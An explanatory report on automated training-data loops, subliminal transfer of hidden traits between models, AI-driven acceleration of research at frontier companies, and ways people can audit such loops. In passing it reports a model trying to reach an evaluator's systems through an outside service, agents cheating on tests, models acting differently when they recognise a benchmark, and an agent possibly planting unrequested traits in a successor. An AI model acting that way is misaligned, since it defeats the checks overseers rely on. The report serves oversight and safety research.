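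Hidden traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the transfer is far stronger when they do. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability, so transfer between them may be even weaker in practice.

Tang and colleagues found less protection in on-policy distillation, a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where no animal appears in the text, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed those names from the calculation.

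Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model that favours, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. Filters remove answers that refer to the country, but some of the preference still reaches the student. Follow-up work traced this to slight hints in the wording, which people and language-model judges can often identify once they read the data closely. Using a teacher from a different family therefore protects a student better against hidden patterns in numbers than against a slant in prose, but people have a better chance of finding the slant.

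### Whether LoRA causes the effect

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the whole phenomenon was a side effect of cheap fine-tuning. The weights that LoRA adds to an existing matrix, W₀, come from multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

`W = W₀ + (α/r) BA`.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, rose to a peak as rank increased, and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the transfer disappeared.

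In November, Feng and colleagues objected that Nief and colleagues had used a single learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, for all ranks, although low ranks need a much higher one. With a suitable rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

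When Feng and colleagues increased the data to 500,000 different lists, however, the preference transferred strongly under full training and at every LoRA rank they tested. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer under full training in a much smaller model. Full training therefore does not reliably prevent transfer, and LoRA is not the cause, although it greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

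Feng and colleagues suggest that any pressure towards simple solutions has this effect. A student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists. If its capacity is limited, or if there are too many lists to memorise, it may be simpler to learn the teacher's preference, a single change that explains them all. Two results support this. High-rank students barely picked up the preference from 10,000 lists, but they did pick it up when training penalised large weight changes. They also acquired a weaker preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800 different ones.

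For each setting, Feng and colleagues report results from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherent text. Their results show how strong the effect can get, so a developer who chose the rate for other reasons might see a weaker effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and this finding has held up better. One student that had learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An evaluator that tests the student with a system prompt not used in training could easily miss the trait.

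### Related traits and the amount of data

An evaluator can also miss a trait by asking about the wrong thing. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher with one trait affects a student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that favoured emerald sometimes raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". The probabilities of related colours, animals and cities tended to rise together in all 30 tested combinations of model, data type and training method. The data included numbers, Python code and solutions to school mathematics problems.

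The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in 24.7% of cases, about seven times the 3.3% expected if the ranking were random. Closely related answers often gained too. All the teachers and students in these experiments shared a starting model, so it's unclear whether the pattern also holds between different models.

Feng and colleagues found another reason direct questions are unreliable. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests, such as telling a short story. Someone who doesn't know the teacher's trait would have to look at a wide range of ordinary behaviour to find it.

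The evidence points to no single threshold for how much data is needed to pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained one copy of GPT-2 to correct users' mistakes and another to agree with them. They then trained copies of the corrective model on 100 to 8,000 number lists generated by the agreeable one. The share of sycophantic answers jumped by more than 50 percentage points, to about 94%, at around 250 lists and changed little after that. Scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities also declined.

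The sudden jump is a tentative result from a small proof of concept. Vir and Bhatnagar tested only seven amounts of data and graded the answers with a small model that measures text similarity. Students trained on neutral numbers also got worse on public benchmarks, and reasoning fell by about 25% in every model, so some of the damage came from training on numbers. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with a much larger model, 10,000 lists were enough for a low-rank student but not for a high-rank one. The threshold evidently depends on the model, the trait and the training method, so a developer can't assume that a small dataset is safe.

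### Which loops meet the conditions

Students lose more variety with each generation when they learn from the output of earlier students, with little or no original data and no reliable outside check. A hidden trait passes most easily when the student imitates a teacher and both started from the same model, but the teacher differs from that model in some way. The loops in the earlier sections meet these conditions to very different degrees.

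| Loop | Whose output the student imitates | Can losses build up over rounds? | Same starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataEnvGym | GPT-4o's | Hardly, because the teacher never changes | No |
| RSIBench-Data, main runs | Mostly Opus 4.8's | Hardly, because the student restarts each round | No |
| RSIBench-Data, Kimi K2.6 trial | Its own copy's | Hardly, because the teacher never changes | Yes |
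| Autodata | None; it learns from marks on its own answers | No, because it trains only once | No |
| STaR | Its own | Yes, though an answer key removes errors | Yes |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Its own | Yes, though another model supplies the prompts | Yes |
| RSI-Env, Self runs | Its own | Yes, if the system trains its model more than once | Yes |

A fixed teacher can still write narrow data, but the data doesn't get narrower because of what the student has learned. Autodata's student is also less exposed to hidden traits, because the experiments on subliminal learning mostly involve imitation. Marks and the choice of questions might still carry a trait, however. In one method that Feng and colleagues studied, a biased model only selected examples from an existing dataset, and students trained on its selection acquired the bias.

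A teacher identical to its student has nothing new to pass on, so sharing a starting model isn't enough by itself. But an agent's harness usually gives it a long system prompt, and in the number experiments a system prompt was enough to create the trait. Instructions meant only for the teacher could therefore affect the student. In a loop with several rounds, a checkpoint that had learned a bad behavior, such as cheating on tests, might also pass it to its successor through data that people had checked and found harmless. An agent could in principle do this deliberately, to give a student properties nobody had asked for.

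DataEnvGym and RSIBench-Data both train with LoRA on fairly small datasets. Feng and colleagues found that low-rank LoRA can pass on a trait from a small dataset when full training doesn't. The students in DataEnvGym and RSIBench-Data are protected mainly because their teachers come from other companies. A self-improving system, like the one in the Self runs of RSI-Env, lacks that protection because its teacher and student are the same model by design.

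## What AI companies have automated, and how much faster it makes them

Leading AI companies have published a good deal about how they use agents to write code and run experiments, but very little about how they use agents to make training data. Building a new model requires all three, and automating one doesn't automate the others.

### Writing code

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

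Staff have also estimated the gain themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about a new model, Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI. Polls like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the framing and granularity of its questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

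### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training runs won't speed up 52-fold. But every model gets the same task, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows progress at this kind of work.

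Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that the supervision closed:

`(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)`.

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The comparison is unequal because two people work perhaps 80 hours between them in a week. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

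Deciding what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose idea was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These results don't measure how Claude would do at a typical decision, because Anthropic selected both sets of moments by how well the researcher had done.

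OpenAI has made similar claims with less detail. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress.

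OpenAI also has an internal index of how well its models do AI research. The tasks include debugging research systems, optimising training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5. The index can be used to rank models, but a difference in points doesn't show how much time a model saves or how fast OpenAI is moving. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It has released several newer models since then.

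### Making training data

*When AI builds itself* has no figures on training data, including how much of Claude's training data Claude writes, selects or checks. It divides model building into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting them.

The closest thing to a disclosure from OpenAI is a report in The Decoder that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model by itself, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Agents in PostTrainBench have to find or write the data when they post-train a model, but post-training can also mean running a recipe on a dataset that people have already prepared. How much of the loop Sol controlled depends heavily on which of these it did.

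Other developers have published more about their data, but not about the data for their main products. Meta described Autodata in detail, but the student model in those experiments was a small one from another company. The Zhongguancun Academy rated how autonomous its agents were on each task, but for a model with 7 billion parameters. People outside the leading companies cannot tell from these publications to what extent agents plan and produce the data for the largest models.

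Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of public measurement: how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. The first would presumably include data work. But a single number for all research and development wouldn't show how much of the data work agents do, since they could be writing nearly all the code and very little of the data, or the reverse.

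The two companies are clearer about what people still decide. At OpenAI, people choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide on scaling up, pausing and releasing systems. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing important problems, knowing which results to believe and recognising when to give up on an approach. In a data loop, these roles correspond to setting the goal and deciding what to do with the result. These descriptions leave open who plans the data, checks the examples and writes the tests.

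### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic by interviewing around 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

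METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

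The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

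The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the released models alone. Adding the unreleased models makes a sustained acceleration much more plausible. The estimate also surprised people who follow the subject closely. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

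METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the 80% applies to the increase, then without AI's contribution the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

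### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose those removals. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

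Readers can see and dispute the benchmark analysis, but the redactions hide METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can't check those two points and have to take METR's word for them. METR's word is more credible than the company's because METR doesn't take payment and could report what it was not free to show.

An earlier episode suggests why outside access is still useful. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was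 accurate, but a reader would probably not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to 2.

Anthropic uses the factor of 2 as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Why a faster part speeds up the whole much less

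An agent that makes data ten times faster doesn't make a company develop models ten times faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

`1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)`

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that one cycle of improving a model takes 100 hours: 40 for data work, 10 for human checks and 50 for everything else. No company has published such a breakdown, so these hours are purely illustrative. If data work becomes ten times as fast, it takes 4 hours and the cycle takes 64, which makes the whole only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant data would give no more than 1.67.

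The table continues the illustration, with people always taking 10 hours for their checks.

| What becomes faster | Data work | Other work | Human checks | Total hours | Speed-up | Checks as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| Data work, 10 times | 4 | 50 | 10 | 64 | 1.56 | 16% |
| All but the checks, 10 times | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
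| All but the checks, 100 times | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% |
| All but the checks, instantly | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

At the start, halving the time for checks would save 5 hours out of 100, and few managers would bother. Once everything else is 100 times as fast, the same cut would shorten the cycle from 10.9 hours to 5.9, while reducing the time for everything else to zero would save less than one hour. A company in a race would then have a strong reason to check less, or to hand the checks to another model, even if everyone there thought the checks were important.

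Real work is more complicated than this. Reviewers can work while the agents continue, and people can check only a sample or every tenth round. But faster agents produce more to check, so the 10 hours could grow.

Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool can catch problems that people don't. But the test doesn't show how often the tool would miss problems that people catch, which a company would need to know before replacing human reviewers with it. Replacing them is probably riskier for training data, because a hidden trait or a missing kind of example doesn't cause a crash.

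### How much faster the researchers would have to be

The same reasoning can be applied in reverse to METR's result. If overall progress is now twice as fast, and AI speeds up only part of the work behind it, that part must be much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

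The calculation starts by treating a model's abilities as the product of two things:

`effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute`.

Compute multipliers are better algorithms and designs, which get more out of the same chips. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so if the multipliers used to grow at rate m and compute at rate c, the total grew at m + c. To double that total while compute still grows at c, the multipliers must grow at 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times their old rate. That is 3 times their old rate if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if compute contributed half as much as the multipliers. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

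Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

`rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)`.

With the same compute, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the figure at about 12, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate, but these reports have all the weaknesses that METR identified in staff estimates in May.

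The result depends heavily on using a square root. Before any allowance for new ideas getting harder to find, labour would have to rise 8 to 27 times if it counted for one third and experiments for two thirds, but only 3 to 5 times if labour counted for two thirds. The estimate of 10 is therefore rough, but any version of the calculation implies that people at Anthropic now work under very different conditions from two years ago.

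*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) makes the same point with an analogy: if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

### Whether safety work can keep up

Linch also writes that the world is already in the early to middle stages of recursive self-improvement, while Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet". They hardly disagree about the facts, but they define the term differently. Linch counts any AI that speeds up the making of better AI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and the UK AI Security Institute's definition is close to Anthropic's. Readers therefore need to know which definition a writer is using to understand a claim that self-improvement "has begun".

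The more important disagreement is about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra argues that it could, because better models speed up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. Cotra says that extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence within a year. Any such acceleration leaves less time for safety work. At twice the old rate, Anthropic made about 22 weeks' worth of earlier progress during METR's 11 weeks there, and METR's findings were already out of date.

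Anthropic says that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and that these faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

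Limited compute is one of several reasons to expect slower progress. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and automated coding doesn't speed up chip factories or power grids. Anthropic includes these limits in a scenario where the trend stalls, which it considers unlikely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though this finding comes from the analysis that Anthropic redacted.

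People still choose the direction of research, which may also limit how much faster companies can go. Anthropic responds that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Research judgement may also improve as other abilities have, and the rise from 51% to 64% in the test of next steps is some evidence of this. But that test covered small decisions within a session. Choosing what a company should work on for the next year is a different skill, and nobody can score it until the year is over.

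Weak evaluators could slow the loop too. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement has worked best where a reliable signal shows what counts as better. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where such signals exist. Lorica thinks it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. If progress on that work is slower, the twofold figure overstates how fast models are becoming useful in general.

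This last limit could make the safety problem worse, though. If AI mostly speeds up work that a program can score, it will speed up much of the work on capabilities but only some of the work on safety. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the gap on a safety problem, but that problem came with a score. There is no comparable score for whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tested, or whether its training data carries a trait nobody has thought to look for.

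## How people can check a loop whose data they did not choose

A loop can produce a million training examples that no one chose or will read in full. People can still approve the plan, read a sample of the data, record where each item came from, keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach, test the student for abilities and traits outside the goal, and decide whether to deploy a new checkpoint.

### Approving the plan

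A plan is usually short enough to read, like the order for 700 sums with carries and 300 without. A reviewer can use it to spot a wrong goal, a lopsided mix, or a missing category, such as sums with two carries in a row. In DataEnvGym, a good list of skills supplied by people also made the teaching more effective.

But the plan doesn't show what the engine later writes. In AutoDataBench, finished tasks often lacked the behavior the agent said it was targeting.

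A sensible plan for training data can also have side effects. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and that models pick up patterns nobody meant to include. One model that had learned to reject false claims also rejected true ones. Removing some of the rejection examples reduced the problem, as did adding examples of accepting true claims, and the model still rejected over 90% of false claims. A reviewer who saw only the plan for the rejection data would probably have approved it, because the fault came from a lack of examples of accepting true claims in the rest of the data.

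### Reading a sample

If a share p of the items is faulty and someone reads n items at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty item is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`.

Suppose that 250 of a million items are faulty, so the faulty share, p, is 0.00025. Someone who reads 1,000 items at random has only a 22% chance of finding at least one faulty item. To have a 95% chance, they need to read about 3/p items, or 12,000. At a minute each, that takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. Even if all of the first 1,000 items are fine, the full set could still plausibly contain up to 3,000 faulty ones.

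All of this assumes that the reader recognises every faulty item. If the reader spots only a share r of them, p in the formula becomes r × p.

| Items read | Reader spots every fault | Reader spots half | Reader spots one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 120,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

For a preference hidden in lists of numbers, r (the chance that a reader spots a faulty item) is close to zero, so reading more doesn't help. For more ordinary faults, a team can estimate r by planting known faulty items in the sample and counting how many the readers find.

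Finding one faulty item also leaves the other 249 faulty items in the data. To find them, people need to know what the faulty items have in common, such as a source document or a prompt version.

### Recording where each item came from

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, write that a record must connect a source to the item generated from it, the item to a fixed list of training data, the list to the training run that used it, and the run to the resulting model's behavior. If any connection is missing, several histories fit the same record. For example, a generator could produce identical training examples from two source documents. If nobody recorded which document it used, no later analysis of the example can show which one it was.

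Chang and Zhu propose a minimum set of things to keep. In a loop run by an agent, the record also needs the plan.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What people can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent's instructions, the results it saw and each version of the plan | Why the loop made this data |
| Generating model | Its exact version and training history, its full prompt and its settings | Whether the teacher and student share a starting model, and what the teacher was told |
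| Items | A digital fingerprint of each item and its source | Which other items came from a bad source |
| Filters | Their versions, their scores and the rejected items | Whether a filter removed a whole kind of example |
| Training run | The exact list of items, the starting checkpoint and the settings | Which models trained on a faulty item |
| Result | The checkpoint and its answers in each test | Which run to investigate when a behavior appears |

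*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for making synthetic data, recommends keeping the dropped examples, prompts and validation scores, since people select synthetic data as well as generate it. During development, these records are often as useful as the final data. In RSI-Dojo, for instance, a reviewer who read the rejected sessions would see that the filters had removed most of the hard mathematics.

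It also matters what the generating model was trained on. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data from private data, recommends recording every checkpoint used to make the data and the datasets each checkpoint was trained on. This record can itself be sensitive. If it lists the people whose medical histories went into the original dataset, it needs strict access controls even when the synthetic data is anonymous.

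Keeping complete records is hard. Chang and Zhu audited a system that generates Japanese speech for care handoffs. For the later steps, they confirmed that two training runs had used the same 182 items and that the stored answers covered exactly the 39 held-out items. But they couldn't trace the items back to exactly what had produced them, and nobody can reliably add the missing details afterwards. The system had recorded the generating models under general names that can refer to different versions over time, and one prompt used for checking had no version number.

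### Tracing a behavior back to its data

A complete record narrows down which items could have caused a behavior, but it doesn't show which ones did. The most direct test is to remove the suspected items, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changes. Since this is too expensive to repeat for every suspect, researchers estimate the effect instead. A common formula for the influence of a document d on an answer q is

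`score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)`.

Here ∇L(d) describes how training on the document changes the model's weights, and ∇L(q) describes which changes would make the answer more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for the model being more sensitive to some changes than others. The score is high when the two changes point in the same direction.

These estimates can be very accurate for small models. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-perfect predictions of how a model's output changes when random examples are missing from its training data, but its language test used a version of GPT-2 with only 125 million parameters.

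Tracing what a model learned back to its training documents is harder with larger models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N that a method ranked highest. When only one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. This is a problem for data loops because they typically write hundreds of examples to teach the same skill.

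Part of the problem is that the usual calculation multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the trained model gives it. The model often gives its highest probabilities to the tokens that state the fact, and a token with a probability of 99% keeps only 1% of its weight. Averaging over the whole document dilutes the evidence further. Removing the 1 − p factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. On an outside benchmark, removing the factor also improved results for every method tested, but nobody has shown that this works for the data of a full post-training run.

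Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) ran a more varied test in *DataDignity*. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models about the articles, sometimes in disguised wording. Their best method placed a correct source among its top ten candidates 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best standard search method. An auditor who read all ten candidates from the better method would still miss the source almost half the time.

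Facts are also easier to trace than traits, because a trait need not appear in any particular answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that was half harmless and half faulty, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model more "evil" than training on everything, so a small part of a dataset can cause most of the harm.

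Kowal and colleagues also tried the method on real conversations between people and assistants. Training on all of them raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5% that a simple method ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions, with an "evil" score of 0.8. This was the best of the settings they tried, so a repeat might do less well, but the result suggests that tracing methods can help people choose data before training as well as investigate it afterwards.

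That simple method took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. A million examples would therefore take about 16 hours with the simple method and 13 days with influence functions. However, the simple method sometimes failed completely when the data did not resemble the trait, as when mistakes in school mathematics made a model more "evil". A preference hidden in number lists would probably be even harder to detect, but Kowal and colleagues did not test one.

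Different methods can also give different answers. In most of these experiments, scores from two related methods had a correlation of only about 0.4. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An auditor should therefore use more than one method and choose them before seeing the results.

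### Protecting the tests and approving the checkpoint

PostTrainBench let agents use the final test questions and relied on a judge to catch cheating. RSI-Env kept its evaluator outside the agent's sandbox, which makes it much harder to copy questions or change the scoring. A loop can still fit its data to the scores it receives, so it also needs a held-out test.

The barrier has to withstand attempts to get past it. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

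A protected test can still measure too little. Systems in RSI-Env lost abilities unrelated to their goals, so every round needs tests of things it wasn't supposed to change. Abilities are fairly easy to test, but traits are harder because someone has to think of the right question. A student model may mention its teacher's favourite animal only with a certain system prompt, or only when telling a story. The tests should include many ordinary requests, with and without the training prompt, and compare the new checkpoint's answers with the old one's.

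Models also increasingly recognize tests, which weakens any evaluator. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found in a small and tentative experiment that this awareness can affect behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

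If all of these checks miss a fault, a person can still refuse to use the checkpoint and keep the old one. That decision has to cover use inside the company too, because a checkpoint that becomes the next teacher can pass on its faults before any customer sees it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment and includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Whoever approves a checkpoint relies on evidence from the other checks and has to understand it for the approval to be worth much.

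### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, would question them as examiners do at a thesis defence. If nobody could explain the work, the company would have to stop building on it.

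An audit covers one "contribution", such as an experiment, a change to a training recipe or the addition of a new dataset. A whole data loop could be a single contribution. Even if hundreds of agents did the work, it still counts as one contribution, and the people who directed them and accepted the results must answer for all of it. The company suggests who should attend the audit, but the auditors check the names against records of who did the work and can require others to attend. No individual has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions on each important point.

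The contributors need to thoroughly understand the design (including which datasets they used), how the software behaves, and why they made their changes. They also need to know the main findings and the analysis of the results well. They don't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

For the arithmetic loop, an auditor might ask why 300 of the 1,000 sums had no carries, how the team knew that the calculator's check worked and what happened after a round when the score fell. A team could answer all these questions and still have a hidden trait in its data, but asking them would expose a team that didn't know which model had written the data or what that model's system prompt contained.

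Several rules make it harder to pass by cramming or by letting an AI answer:

- The auditors prepare without telling the contributors, then schedule the meeting too soon for them to catch up. If it doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.
- The contributors can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
- They have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The auditors look for documents that show what people understood at the time, and can ask follow-up questions that weren't on the agenda.

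The documents are probably the weakest of these safeguards, because an agent can write a convincing explanation as it works and still have nobody read it. Unplanned questions are harder to prepare for. The auditors can also use AI to prepare, but they must conduct the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for fixing a gap in a less important area. After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work, and an executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly or the failure affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally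 remain in place until it decides. The company may not punish individuals for a failed audit, because punishment would give them more reason to hide what they don't know.

Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they would choose some at random and others because of warning signs. By the same sampling formula, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. If 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have that chance. These numbers are far smaller than 12,000 because the assumed failure rates are much higher.

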